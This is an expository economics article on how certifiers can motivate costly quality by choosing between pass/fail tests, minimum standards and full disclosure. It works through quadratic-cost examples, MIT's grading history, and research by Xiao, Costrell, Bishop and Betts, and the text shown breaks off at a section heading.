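# Pass/fail tests versus full disclosure when agents choose costly quality

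## The problem: a certifier, costly quality and a market that sees only the rating

Schools, licensing boards and product-testing bodies rate qualities that outsiders cannot easily observe, such as what a student has learned or how well a firm has built a boiler. Economic theory treats these ratings as both information and incentives. If employers or buyers pay according to the rating, the rule that determines it affects how much effort people put into quality. The certifier is the body that writes the rule, and the agent is the student, worker or firm being rated. A certifier that cannot pay agents can still choose how much detail to report. It may publish the exact quality of every agent, only whether quality reaches a threshold, or exact quality only at or above a threshold.

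The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) grades the same students in turn under rough versions of a pass/fail test, a minimum standard with grades above it, and full disclosure. According to *First Year*, a page of MIT's catalogue, a first-term subject appears on the transcript as a pass if the student earns a C or better, and does not appear if the student earns a D or an F. In the second term, the transcript shows an A, a B or a C, but still omits a D or an F. Ordinary A to F grades begin in the second year. The match is loose because letter grades are less precise than exact scores.

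Worries about effort helped produce that sequence. MIT put first-year students on pass/fail as an experiment in 1968 and stopped recording fails in 1973. In *Freshman Pass/No Record Grading and Advanced Placement Policy* (2000), a faculty subcommittee proposed keeping this system for the autumn, when it takes pressure off students who are still settling in, and using the A, B, C or no-record system in the spring. Instructors in the required science subjects had described students who played subtle games to "get by" on less than full effort. First-year students also averaged lower grades than older ones (3.8 against 4.1) and put noticeably less time into required science subjects than into others. According to *Removing Pass/NR Improved Freshman Grades, CUP Reports* (2008), in the student newspaper The Tech, the change took effect in 2002–03 and the share of Ds and Fs among first-year students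 then fell. But MIT began requiring first-year students to live in dormitories at almost the same time, so the drop is weak evidence of the effect of grading alone.

### The model

*Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao, 2024) builds on the model in *Optimal Quality Certification* (Zapechelnyuk, 2020) and reduces the certifier's choice to a few parts.

Each agent has an ability θ that nobody else can see. The certifier and the market know only the distribution of ability in the population, which has density f, and F(θ) is the share of agents with ability at or below θ. An agent chooses a quality level q ≥ 0 at cost c(q)/θ, so a given quality costs more able agents less. The function c starts at zero with a slope of zero and gets steeper as q rises, so the first small increase in quality costs almost nothing and each further increase of the same size costs more than the last. A convenient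 case is c(q) = q²/2. An agent of ability 1 then has a cost of 0.5 for quality 1 and 2 for quality 2, and an agent of ability one half has twice the cost for each.

Events run in a fixed order:

1. Agents learn their own ability.
2. The certifier publicly commits to a rule that attaches a result to every quality level.
3. Each agent chooses a quality, and chooses whether to take the test at all.
4. The market sees the result, and nothing else, and pays the quality it expects from an agent with that result.

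The market is competitive, so employers bid pay up to the agent's expected worth. The agent's payoff is this pay minus the cost of quality, c(q)/θ. An agent who skips the test has no reason to supply costly quality, and employers know this, so they pay that agent nothing.

Employers in this model care about quality and have no separate interest in ability, which fits schooling that teaches people something useful. In Michael Spence's well-known signalling model, employers pay for ability, and study only proves that a student has it. Xiao treats that as a different problem with different answers. The same structure covers consumer goods. *Optimal Quality Certification* is about producers, and *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) summarises that paper's set-up: a regulator fixes a certification rule, a producer chooses a price and a quality, and a consumer who sees the price and the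 rating, but not the quality, decides whether to buy. Xiao notes that, under certain assumptions about demand, a regulator who wants the largest consumer surplus faces the same problem as one who wants the highest average quality.

In the basic version of the model, the certifier aims to maximize average quality and ignores what agents spend to achieve it. It would therefore always like more quality, even when an agent finds that further improvement is no longer worth the cost.

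### Commitment, and the missing payments

The public promise in step 2 matters a good deal. Suppose a school wants its graduates to earn high salaries and can choose its reports at the end of the year. Once the studying is over, it would be tempted to call everyone excellent. Employers would expect this and ignore the reports, so students would have little reason to work. MIT's policy on "hidden" grades is an example of a real commitment. First-year students can learn the letter behind a first-term pass, for their own education and for advising, but MIT undertakes never to release it to any outside person or organisation.

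A certifier that cares only about quality can also easily keep its promise. By the time it reports the results, the agents have already chosen their quality, and changing the report cannot raise it.

Payments that depend on the result would be a more obvious tool, but the model forbids them between certifier and agent. Xiao observes that certification fees usually have to be flat sums that the agent pays upfront, often because of law or custom. One reason is to keep the certifier honest. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, recall that after the financial crisis of 2007–2009 regulators partly blamed the fees of credit rating agencies, since an agency that earns more from a good rating has a motive to give good ratings. The reforms that followed in the United States included proposals for flat fees, due whatever the rating.

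If the certifier could charge or pay agents according to their results, the choice of rating would not matter. For example, suppose agents pass a test at quality 0.6 and earn 0.6 for a pass and nothing for a fail. A certifier that published every quality exactly could create the same incentives by charging agents below 0.6 all their pay and agents above 0.6 the excess over 0.6. Net pay at every quality would be the same as under the test, so every agent would make the same choice. Xiao proves more generally that two combinations of rating and fee lead to the same behaviour if they leave agents the same net pay at each quality.

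A certifier could also raise quality further with payments than with ratings alone. If it could transfer money freely, at no cost to itself, it could induce every agent to supply the highest quality available. If it also valued its revenue, it would settle for lower quality. A flat fee is the same at every quality, so it cannot change the reward for doing better, and the design of the rating matters again.

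### Full disclosure

Under full disclosure the market sees q and pays q. The agent picks the quality that maximises q − c(q)/θ. One more unit of quality brings in one more unit of pay and costs c′(q)/θ, where c′ is the slope of c, so the agent stops where

c′(q) = θ.

With c(q) = q²/2, the slope is q, so disclosed quality equals ability. An agent of ability 0.8 supplies quality 0.8 at a cost of 0.4 and keeps 0.4. In general, an agent of ability θ keeps θ/2, so a flat testing fee of t would drive away everyone with ability below 2t.

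Under full disclosure, agents earn the full value of any extra quality. Xiao warns against inferring that no other rating could motivate them more. When a rating has a threshold, most small improvements earn nothing, but the one that takes an agent over the threshold can earn a great deal.

### What the market learns from a coarse rating

The effect of a threshold depends on what employers pay when they see only a "pass". A pass covers every quality from the threshold up, so it might seem that they should pay some average over that range.

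Employers can work out the quality behind each result. Suppose again that the threshold is 0.6. Everyone who passes gets the same pay, whatever it is, and quality above 0.6 costs more than quality of exactly 0.6, so nobody who passes supplies more than 0.6. Employers therefore pay 0.6 for a pass. Similarly, every quality below 0.6 earns a fail, and the cheapest of these is zero, so employers pay zero for a fail.

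Nothing in this depends on there being only two results. Take any deterministic rating, meaning one under which a given quality always gets the same result. Among the qualities that share a result, agents choose only the lowest. The market therefore infers quality correctly, and each agent's pay equals the quality that agent has supplied. Coarse ratings in this model do not leave employers any less well informed about quality than full disclosure would. They change what agents do. (Employers learn less about ability, but they were not paying for that.)

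The conclusion assumes that agents control their quality exactly. If luck affected their work, their quality would vary above and below the pass mark. A certifier could also deliberately make pay differ from quality by adding chance to the rating.

Because the market correctly infers quality from the rating, choosing a deterministic rating amounts to writing a list of quality levels, each of which earns its own value, and letting agents choose from it. The list always includes zero. Full disclosure adds every other quality level, while a pass/fail test adds only the threshold. Zapechelnyuk solved the certification problem by treating it as what economists call delegation, in which a superior fixes the permitted actions and a better-informed subordinate picks among them.

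### What a minimum standard does

A pass/fail test reports only whether quality reaches a minimum standard, q₀. Economists call the intermediate rating lower censorship. It reports exact quality at or above q₀ and hides quality below it. Both are common. Xiao gives bar examinations and UL and ISO product certificates as examples of pass/fail tests, and schools that release precise scores above a failing grade as examples of lower censorship.

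Consider first an agent who would rather not reach the standard. Since anything short of q₀ earns nothing, this agent's best alternative is to supply nothing. Meeting the standard exactly brings in q₀ and costs c(q₀)/θ, so the agent meets it if q₀ is at least c(q₀)/θ. The agent who is just indifferent has the cutoff ability

θ₀ = c(q₀)/q₀.

The right-hand side is the average cost per unit of quality at the standard, before adjusting for ability. Because c rises at an increasing rate, this average cost rises with q₀, so more people give up when the standard is stricter. In the quadratic case, θ₀ = q₀/2, so everyone whose ability is at least half the standard meets it.

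Under lower censorship some agents want to go beyond the standard. They are the ones who would have supplied more than q₀ under full disclosure, that is, those with ability above c′(q₀). The standard does not bind them, and they carry on as before. Average cost is always below marginal cost when c curves upwards, so c(q₀)/q₀ is smaller than c′(q₀) and there is always a range of abilities between the two. Lower censorship thus splits the ability scale into three regions:

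- **Exclusion**, below c(q₀)/q₀. Agents give up and supply zero.
- **Bunching**, from c(q₀)/q₀ to c′(q₀). Agents of different ability all supply exactly q₀, which is more than they would have supplied under full disclosure.
- **Full revelation**, above c′(q₀). Agents supply their disclosed quality, and the market sees it.

With quadratic costs, the boundaries are at q₀/2 and q₀. A pass/fail test has the same cutoff and excludes the same agents, but the bunching extends to the highest ability level because even the strongest agents get no reward for exceeding q₀.

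Suppose abilities run from near zero up to 1. The quality each agent supplies in the quadratic case is then as follows.

| Ability θ | Full disclosure | Pass/fail, q₀ = 0.6 | Lower censorship, q₀ = 0.6 | Either rating, q₀ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

A pass/fail standard can draw more quality from an agent than full disclosure does. Under full disclosure, the agent of ability 0.4 supplies quality of 0.4 and keeps 0.2 after costs. A standard of 0.6 removes that option, because quality of 0.4 now fails and earns nothing. Meeting the standard costs 0.45 and leaves the agent only 0.15, but that is still better than zero, so the agent supplies 0.6. The agent of ability 0.2 would have to spend 0.9 to earn 0.6, so this agent gives up, and the quality of 0.2 that full disclosure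 would have drawn out is lost.

Letter grades set several standards, and the same arithmetic applies to each. If a school gives a low pass at 0.4 and a high pass at 0.8, an agent of ability 0.6 is indifferent between them. Agents with ability between 0.2 and 0.6 choose the lower standard, and those above 0.6 choose the higher one. With quadratic costs, each switching point lies halfway between neighbouring standards, just as the cutoff q₀/2 lies halfway between zero and q₀.

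### When the two ratings come to the same thing

In the table's last column, where the standard is 1.2, it makes no difference whether the certifier reports quality above the standard. The most able agent, with ability 1, would supply only 1.0 under full disclosure, so no agent who meets the standard wants to exceed it. More generally, a pass/fail test and lower censorship with the same standard q₀ produce the same behaviour from every agent when q₀ is at least the quality the most able agent would supply under full disclosure.

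The two rules would still treat an agent who supplied 1.5 differently, giving credit for 1.5 under lower censorship and only 1.2 under pass/fail. But quality of 1.5 would cost even the most able agent 1.125 and leave 0.375, compared with 0.48 from stopping at 1.2, so agents behave the same under both rules. With a lower standard, every agent's quality is at least as high under lower censorship as under pass/fail, and it is higher for those whose ability exceeds c′(q₀).

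At the other extreme, suppose the standard is no higher than the quality the least able agent would supply under full disclosure. Lower censorship then changes nothing, since everyone would have met the standard anyway, while a pass/fail test leads agents to lower their quality to the standard. An intermediate standard can raise quality without making anyone give up. For example, if the least able agent has ability 0.3, every agent meets a standard of 0.6, and those with ability between 0.3 and 0.6 supply more than they would under full disclosure.

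### The balance between giving up and trying harder

How much quality does lower censorship gain from the agents who stretch, and how much does it lose from those who give up? The model has an exact answer, which comes from multiplying an agent's payoff by θ. Under any deterministic rating the result is θq − c(q), because pay equals quality. If ability rises a little, this amount rises at the rate q. (The agent may also adjust q, but near the best choice a small adjustment makes no difference.) Adding up from zero ability, where the amount is zero, gives

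θq(θ) − c(q(θ)) = ∫₀^θ q(x) dx.

The right-hand side is the area under the curve of quality against ability, up to the agent's ability. If the least able actual agent has ability above zero, the curve continues below that point with the choices that less able agents would have made.

An agent strong enough to ignore the standard supplies the same quality under lower censorship as under full disclosure, so the left-hand side is the same under both, and so is the area under the curve. Lower censorship drops the curve to zero in the exclusion region and raises it to q₀ in the bunching region, so the area lost in the first region must equal the area gained in the second. With quadratic costs, each area is a triangle of size q₀²/8, or 0.045 for a standard of 0.6.

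The areas give every ability level equal weight, but in a real population some levels are more common than others. The standard does better when more agents are in the range where people raise their quality to meet it, and worse when more are in the range where people give up.

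## The case for full disclosure

Because full disclosure pays agents the full value of any extra quality, no other rating produces a larger surplus, meaning the value of quality to employers minus what agents spend on supplying it. The proof takes two lines:

1. Employers bid pay up to expected quality, so total pay equals total quality under any rating, and the agents between them keep the whole surplus, which is the sum of q − c(q)/θ over the population.
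2. Full disclosure pays q for quality q, so each agent chooses the q that makes q − c(q)/θ as large as possible, and a sum cannot be larger than when every term in it is at its maximum.

Line 1 also covers ratings that use chance. Xiao shows that chance can shift pay from one agent to another but leaves average pay equal to average quality. Among deterministic ratings, no individual agent does worse under full disclosure than under any alternative, because full disclosure lets agents choose from every quality level, and having more options cannot make them worse off.

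Under full disclosure, no agent gives up, and none stops early for lack of a reward. With quadratic costs, an agent of ability 1 earns 0.5 after costs, compared with 0.42 if they stop at a pass mark of 0.6 under a pass/fail test.

Under full disclosure, the certifier also needs to know very little, because the condition for the agent's choice, c′(q) = θ, does not involve the ability density. A certifier that sets a threshold has to estimate how many agents will raise their quality to meet it and how many will give up, and a bad estimate can make the outcome much worse.

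The proof is about surplus, but a certifier may want more quality than agents would freely choose, in which case the weight it gives to their costs matters a great deal. The proof also takes those costs as the agents see them. In *Incentives and Equity Under Standards-Based Reform*, Betts and Costrell (2000) point out that many students care mostly about the present, so they value achievement less than their parents do, or than they will themselves as adults. A defender of disclosure therefore has reason to show that it raises achievement as well as efficiency. Two American economists, John Bishop and Robert Costrell, argued that it would raise achievement in high schools.

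### Employers who see only a diploma

For students who went straight from school to work, American high schools in the 1980s were close to a pass/fail system. *Why the Apathy in American High Schools?* (Bishop, 1989) uses a 1987 survey of small and medium-sized firms. The firms had obtained school transcripts for only 13.7% of the people they hired with twelve or fewer years of schooling, and only 16% of the firms asked such applicants for a grade average. Most employers wanted to know how long applicants had been at school, which diplomas they held and what they had specialised in.

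Some employers tried to find out more. Nationwide Insurance, a company in Ohio, sent high schools more than 1,200 signed requests for records in 1982 and got 93 replies. Replies nearly always took more than two weeks, longer than most jobs take to fill. Aptitude tests were an alternative, but firms cut back sharply on them after 1971 because of federal guidelines on equal employment.

Pay reflected this ignorance. Among people hired for the same or very similar jobs, someone 20% more productive than average typically had a starting wage only 1.6% higher. Students therefore gained from staying in school but gained very little from working hard there. Bishop wanted employers to demand transcripts and schools to issue profiles certifying what each student could do. In Canada, Australia, Japan and Europe, employers asked for examination grades on job applications, and Bishop credited such arrangements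 with part of those countries' lead over the United States in school achievement. Their school systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Better information alone might not have led employers to pay fully for quality. In experiments, grade averages had a large effect on how employers rated applicants, which suggests that they valued the information when they had it. But the pay gap between better and worse producers stayed small even after employers had watched them work. After a year, better producers earned 4% more at non-union firms with about 20 employees, and nothing extra at large ones. Bishop's explanation is that measures of individual output are unreliable, that workers dislike having their pay depend on one supervisor's judgement, and that steep differences in pay damage cooperation. A perfect transcript would not remove any of these obstacles. If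 employers pay only part of the value of extra quality, full disclosure provides only part of the incentive it provides in the model.

Betts and Costrell largely accept Bishop's argument, but they admit they cannot fully explain why employers so often ignore information they could use.

### Choosing the passing level

Costrell (1994), in *A Simple Model of Educational Standards*, built a theory on Bishop's observation. Each student divides time between leisure and study, and study raises future productivity at a diminishing rate. Employers see only whether the student has a diploma. This is the pass/fail test again, with students giving up leisure to become more productive. Graduates produce and earn exactly the passing level y. Students who decide against the diploma earn y₀, the productivity of someone who never made an effort, instead of zero. Costrell leaves out college-bound students,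 who have other credentials to work for.

Every student has a limit, the highest standard that he or she would meet rather than give up. In Costrell's notation F(y) is the share of students whose limit lies below y, and the density f(y) measures how many have a limit right at y. (In Xiao's model these are the agents below and at the cutoff ability.) A policymaker who cares about students' future incomes, and puts no value on their leisure, chooses y to maximise

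V(y) = [1 − F(y)]h(y) + F(y)h(y₀).

Here h(y) is the social value that the policymaker attaches to an income of y. If h is a straight line, the policymaker simply wants the largest total income. If h flattens out as income rises, an extra dollar counts for more when a poor person gets it, and Costrell calls the policymaker egalitarian. The best standard satisfies

[1 − F(y)]h′(y) = f(y)[h(y) − h(y₀)].

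The left-hand side is the gain from raising the standard slightly, because everyone who still passes works harder and becomes more productive. The right-hand side is the loss from the few students on the edge who give up, each of whom drops all the way from y to y₀.

Suppose y₀ is 1 and students' limits are spread evenly between 1 and 2. A policymaker who wants the largest total income sets the standard at 1.5. Half the students graduate, and average income is 1.25.

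An egalitarian sets the standard lower. A higher standard raises graduates' incomes where h is flat, but lowers the incomes of students who give up where h is steep. With h(y) = −1/y, for instance, the standard drops to about 1.41, the share who graduate rises to 59%, and average income falls to 1.243. Costrell shows that the result also holds for policymakers who put some value on leisure, if all students have the same capacity to turn study into productivity. The student on the edge of giving up then values leisure more than the policymaker does, so the policymaker always thinks that student would be better off graduating, and an egalitarian cares more about getting that student to graduate.

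The argument fails if the policymaker judges outcomes by the students' own preferences. The student on the edge of graduating is indifferent, so he no longer affects the calculation. But some graduates would like a higher standard and others a lower one, and an egalitarian policymaker can favor either group, depending on which one the policymaker thinks is worse off.

Parents would choose differently again. A parent who cares only about the child's future income wants the standard set at the child's limit, so under majority voting the median student's limit tends to win. Costrell shows that this limit is higher than the income-maximising standard when limits have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, though the two coincide in the evenly spread example. Parents' preference for a higher standard would explain why large majorities of Americans told pollsters that schools should ask for more.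 *Educational Standards and Parental Investment* describes a model with the opposite tendency, in which parents also decide how much to spend on preparing a child and generally prefer a standard that binds but is lower than the one that would maximise performance.

School districts that set their own standards have a further reason to set them low. Employers cannot fully tell one district's diploma from another's, so they pay a graduate

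w = (1 − λ)y + λȳ,

where y is the standard in the graduate's own district, ȳ is the average elsewhere, and λ measures how far employers lump diplomas together. A district that raises its standard by one unit raises its graduates' pay by only 1 − λ, and graduates of other districts receive the rest. More of its students give up as well, because they would bear the full cost of the extra work for part of the reward. With limits evenly spread between 1 and 2 and quadratic costs, the standard falls from 1.5 to 1.5 − λ/2. If λ is 0.4, every district settles on 1.3, and average income is 1.21 instead of 1.25.

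Central control works when districts are identical, but the answer is less clear when they differ. Costrell (1997), in *Can centralized educational standards raise welfare?*, finds that a uniform standard raises welfare only if employers pool graduates too much, and that it can lower standards in every district. Betts and Costrell explain how standards can fall. Strong districts with high standards raise the pay of graduates everywhere, which lets weak districts demand more without losing too many students. Without that support, a central authority that tailors its standard to the weakest districts may set it lower than those districts would have chosen for themselves. A central minimum that districts may exceed does better than purely local standards, and at least as well as a uniform one.

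Changes in the student body make the choice of standard even harder. If students come to value leisure more, fewer of them will graduate at the old standard, but Costrell shows that a sensible policymaker need not lower it. There may also be fewer students who are only just willing to meet the standard, so raising it would lose fewer graduates. The effect of a fall in unskilled wages is also ambiguous, because giving up becomes more harmful but students become more willing to work to avoid it.

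Full disclosure avoids all these problems. There is no passing level for egalitarians, voters or districts to set wrongly, and students earn what they individually produce, so they do not lose part of the reward to graduates from elsewhere.

### A contrary result about the least able

Julian Betts showed in *The Impact of Educational Standards on the Level and Distribution of Earnings* (1998) that a planner who cares about equality may set a higher standard than one who maximises income. His result differs from Costrell's because the two make different assumptions about people without a diploma. Costrell assumes that they are all equally unproductive, so their pay stays at y₀ whatever the standard. Betts lets them differ in ability, and employers, who cannot tell them apart, pay each of them the group's average productivity.

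If two workers without diplomas are worth 1 and 2 to an employer, each earns the average, 1.5. If a stricter standard now also fails a worker worth 3, the average rises to 2 and the weakest worker gets a raise. The remaining graduates also earn more, because the diploma now marks a more select group. The workers in the middle, who used to pass and now fail, earn less. If the standard is so strict that nobody passes, everyone earns the same.

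This is awkward for full disclosure, under which the weakest worker in the example would earn 1. Betts and Costrell accept that a pass/fail credential shifts income towards the weakest when behaviour is fixed. They do not think this is a good reason to hide information, since the gain comes from being mistaken for someone more skilled. Poor information can also put the wrong people in the top jobs. If accurate placement matters most at the top, the least skilled can bear most of the lost output and end up worse off overall. A higher standard also still discourages some students. Betts and Grogger (2003), in *The Impact of Grading Standards on Student Achievement, Educational Attainment, and Entry-Level Earnings*, found that stricter grading raised test scores but lowered high-school graduation among Black and Hispanic students.

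Betts's effect does not arise in Xiao's model when the rating is deterministic, because employers there pay only for quality and every agent who fails has supplied zero quality.

### Perfect information against the diploma

Costrell expects the weakest and the most motivated students to work harder if employers can see exactly what each student has learned. Under a pass/fail test, the weakest students do nothing because the diploma is out of reach, but they would do some work for a modest raise. The most motivated students would have a reason to go beyond the passing level. Students in the middle would work less, because many of them meet the standard only to avoid the much lower pay of a non-graduate.

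An example elsewhere in Costrell's article lets us calculate the sizes. Each student has one unit of time, and productivity is 1 plus the square root of the time spent studying. Students differ in the weight γ, between 0 and 1, that they put on income relative to leisure, and their elasticity of substitution between the two is one half. A student's limit is then 1 + γ. With perfect information, the same student chooses a productivity of 1 + (1 − √(1 − γ²))/γ.

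| Weight on income γ | Highest standard the student would meet | Productivity with a diploma standard of 1.5 | Productivity with perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.50 | 1.63 |

If γ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, average productivity is 1.31 with perfect information and 1.25 with the best possible diploma standard. If the students are instead identical, all with a γ of 0.5, they will all meet a standard of 1.5, so the policymaker sets it there, and perfect information would lower productivity to 1.27. Between these extremes, with the symmetric bell-shaped distributions of γ that Costrell uses, perfect information gives higher average productivity than the best diploma standard once the standard deviation passes a threshold between 0.17 and 0.19, which is a fairly wide spread on a scale from 0 to 1.

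Full disclosure beats a pass/fail test at lower levels of dispersion if the people who set the standard set it low. In Costrell's extreme case, a policymaker who cares only about the poorest chooses a very low standard, and any dispersion at all is then enough for perfect information to raise total income. Decentralised districts also set lower standards, so disclosure is better in a wider range of cases. Some egalitarian policymakers would still have a motive to suppress information that raised total income.

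Costrell calls the case for perfect information "strong, if not airtight", and concludes that perfect information raises both income and social welfare for most plausible combinations of dispersion, egalitarianism and pooling. This conclusion rests on simulations in a 1992 working paper rather than a theorem, and on Costrell's own assessment of how much students plausibly vary.

Whether full disclosure beats a pass/fail test depends on the assumptions about effort, as the quadratic model shows. If the pass mark puts the cutoff at the median ability, half the agents pass and each supplies quality equal to twice the median ability, so average quality equals the median. Under full disclosure, average quality equals the mean. If ability has a symmetric distribution, the median and mean are the same, so the best pass/fail test does at least as well as full disclosure however much agents differ.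 Costrell's example differs from the quadratic model because of the keenest students. In his example, a student with a γ of 0.9 covers 70% of the distance from no effort to the limit once employers reward every improvement, while agents with quadratic costs all cover exactly half.

A long upper tail in the distribution of ability favors full disclosure even when costs are quadratic, because a few very able agents raise the mean above the median. If ability is exponentially distributed from zero, the best pass/fail test produces about 74% of the average quality that full disclosure does.

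How much a real school would gain from full disclosure among its top students depends on what else those students have to work for. Betts and Costrell note that students aiming for selective colleges already compete for admissions-test scores and advanced-course results, so a coarse diploma does them little harm. Betts and Costrell see more to gain from credentials for students who cannot or will not reach the main standard, and they suggest a separate certificate for persistence and punctuality. If the lesser credential is worth almost as much as the diploma, students who could have earned the diploma settle for less, but if it is worth almost nothing, the weakest students have little to work for.

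## The case for a pass/fail test

Under full disclosure, each agent stops improving once the next increment of quality would cost more than it earns. The agent still makes a net gain, because the earlier increments earned more than they cost. A certifier that wants more quality can use a pass/fail test to make the agent spend that gain on further improvement. The agent then has a single choice between reaching the standard and earning its full value, or earning nothing.

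For an agent of ability 1, producing quality q costs q²/2. Raising quality from 0 to 1 costs 0.5 and earns 1. Raising it from 1 to 2 costs another 1.5 and again earns 1, so under full disclosure the agent stops at quality 1. If the certifier sets a pass mark of 2, the agent must choose between quality 2 and quality 0. Quality 2 earns 2 and costs 2, so the agent is just willing to produce it.

### When all agents are alike

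Suppose costs are quadratic and every agent has the same ability θ, which the certifier knows. Under full disclosure, each agent supplies quality θ and keeps θ/2 after costs. The best pass/fail test sets the standard q₀ so that the cutoff ability c(q₀)/q₀ equals θ, which gives a standard of 2θ. Everyone passes and quality doubles, but agents keep nothing after costs. A cautious certifier would set the standard slightly lower so that agents strictly prefer to pass. At a standard of 1.9, for example, an agent of ability 1 keeps about 0.1.

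No other rating, even one that uses chance, could produce higher average quality here. Average pay equals average quality under any rating, but cost rises faster than quality. If average quality rose above 2θ, agents would on average spend more than they earned, and at least some of them would do better by skipping the test. Costrell finds a milder version of the same effect, in which identical students produce more under a diploma standard than with perfect information.

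Overestimating agents' ability does much more harm than underestimating it. If the certifier sets a standard of 2.1 for agents of ability 1, all of them give up and quality falls to zero. If it sets 1.9, quality is only 5% lower than it could have been. Any standard between 1 and 2 does better than full disclosure, so the certifier can leave a safety margin. A standard of 1.5 still works if agents' costs turn out to be a third higher than the certifier thought. Measurement error complicates the choice further. Bertola (2024) points out in *Performance in Pass-Fail Assessments* that someone facing an imprecise test may aim above the pass mark for safety or below it in the hope of a lucky result.

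### How fast costs rise

The doubling is special to quadratic costs. Suppose instead that the cost function is c(q) = q^k/k, where k is above 1 and a larger k means that costs climb more steeply at high quality. Full disclosure gives the quality at which q^(k−1) = θ. The strictest standard the agent would meet satisfies q^(k−1) = kθ. The second quality is larger than the first by a factor of

k^(1/(k−1)),

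whatever the agent's ability. For an agent of ability 1, the numbers are as follows.

| k | Quality under full disclosure | Share of pay the agent keeps under full disclosure | Quality under the best pass/fail test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 1/3 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 1.29 |

The factor approaches 2.72 as k falls towards 1, and it approaches 1 as k grows without limit. A pass/fail test therefore adds most when each further improvement costs only slightly more than the last. If the cost rises steeply beyond some level of quality, as when a product is already about as safe as the technology allows, even a very strict standard adds little.

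When costs are steep, a pass/fail test raises quality only slightly because extra quality is so expensive. The third column might suggest the opposite, because agents with steep costs keep most of their pay under full disclosure, so the certifier has more to use up. But at k = 10, an agent gives up 0.9 to go from quality 1 to only 1.29.

When agents differ in ability, steep costs do have an advantage for the certifier, because a standard then raises quality over a wider range of abilities relative to the cutoff. The agents who raise their quality to meet a standard q₀ are those with ability between the cutoff, c(q₀)/q₀, and c′(q₀). With these cost functions, the upper limit is k times the cutoff. At k = 3, the standard therefore raises the quality of agents with up to three times the cutoff ability. At k = 1.5, it raises quality more for the agent at the cutoff, but only affects agents with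 up to one and a half times the cutoff ability.

A certifier facing a fairly uniform group can exploit this without losing anyone. If the most able agent is no more than k times as able as the least able, the certifier can set the highest standard that the least able agent will meet, and every other agent then supplies at least as much as under full disclosure. With quadratic costs and abilities spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, a standard of 1 raises average quality from 0.75 to 1. Xiao proves a stronger result for such groups. If the most able agent is less than k times as able as the least able and the ability density is single-peaked, no rating of any kind gives higher average quality than the best pass/fail test. (The best test may be stricter than the one in the example and fail some agents.)

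### Choosing a standard like a monopoly price

When ability varies more widely, some agents give up. A share 1 − F(c(q₀)/q₀) of agents passes, and each of them supplies exactly q₀, so average quality under a pass/fail test is

q₀[1 − F(c(q₀)/q₀)].

With quadratic costs, the cutoff ability is half the standard. Write x for the cutoff, so that the standard is 2x. Average quality becomes

2x[1 − F(x)].

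Apart from the factor of 2, this is a monopolist's revenue. Suppose a seller with no production costs offers one item to each customer at a price x, and the most each customer would pay is θ. A share 1 − F(x) of customers buy, so revenue per customer is x[1 − F(x)]. The best standard is therefore twice the price the monopolist would charge.

Full disclosure also has a counterpart in the shop. It gives average quality equal to mean ability, which is what the seller would collect by charging each customer the most that customer would pay. Let R be the largest revenue per customer that the seller can earn with a single price. The best pass/fail test gives higher average quality than full disclosure exactly when

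2R > mean ability,

or, in the language of the shop, when one price can capture more than half of what the item is worth to all the customers together. If ability is exponentially distributed, for instance, the monopolist captures about 37% of the total, and doubling that gives the previous section's figure of 74%.

The comparison with a monopolist comes from the model's arithmetic, and the certifier collects no money. It is useful because both face the same difficulty. A monopolist who sets one price loses the customers who would have paid less and undercharges those who would have paid more. Similarly, a certifier with one pass mark loses the agents who find it too hard and requires too little of the most able. In return, the certifier can push an agent at the cutoff to twice the quality that full disclosure would induce, which is where the factor of 2 comes from.

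In a population of four agents with the abilities from the first section's table (0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0), average quality under full disclosure is 0.6.

| Standard | Equivalent price | Agents who pass | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.50 |

A monopolist would charge 0.8, sell two items and collect 1.6, which is two thirds of the possible 2.4. The matching standard of 1.6 therefore does a third better than full disclosure. It is the best standard for this group, although half the agents fail it. A standard of 0.4, which everyone meets, does much worse, and so does one that only the ablest agent meets.

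At a standard of 0.8, average quality is the same as under full disclosure, but its distribution changes. The agent of ability 0.2 drops to zero, the agent of ability 0.4 doubles quality to 0.8, the agent of ability 0.8 stays the same, and the agent of ability 1.0 drops to 0.8. A test can therefore lower quality at both ends of the ability scale and raise it in between, with the largest increase among agents just able enough to choose to pass. A standard of 1.6 avoids the loss at the top because no agent in the group would supply that much quality under full disclosure.

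The improvement leaves agents worse off. With the standard at 1.6, the agent of ability 0.8 keeps nothing and the agent of ability 1.0 keeps 0.32, while the other two earn nothing and spend nothing. On average the four keep 0.08, compared with 0.30 under full disclosure. A certifier would choose this test only if it cared much more about quality than about what agents spend to supply it.

The certifier's marginal calculation is also the monopolist's. Raising the price slightly earns more from everyone who still buys and loses the whole price from each customer who leaves, so the best price satisfies

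1 − F(x) = x f(x).

Costrell's condition for the best diploma standard reduces to this one if the policymaker wants to maximize total income and students without a diploma produce nothing. The certifier must therefore know how many agents are close to the cutoff as well as how many are above it, just as a shop must know how many customers a price rise would drive away. The shop can learn this by trying a few prices, but a school that experiments with its pass mark may have to wait years to see how students respond, and the students who give up in the meantime are harmed.

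For other values of k, the comparison still holds if each imaginary customer values the item at the quality that the corresponding agent would supply under full disclosure. The share that a single price must capture is then 1 divided by the factor found earlier, which gives 44% at k = 1.5 and 58% at k = 3. A lower k reduces the required share, but it also spreads the customers' valuations further apart, which makes it harder for one price to capture a large share. A lower k therefore doesn't necessarily favour the test. If ability is spread evenly from zero upwards, the two effects cancel exactly, and the best test ties with full disclosure at every k. The large factor for identical agents at k = 1.5 is a poor guide to a population in which ability varies a lot.

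### When the reward is a place instead of pay

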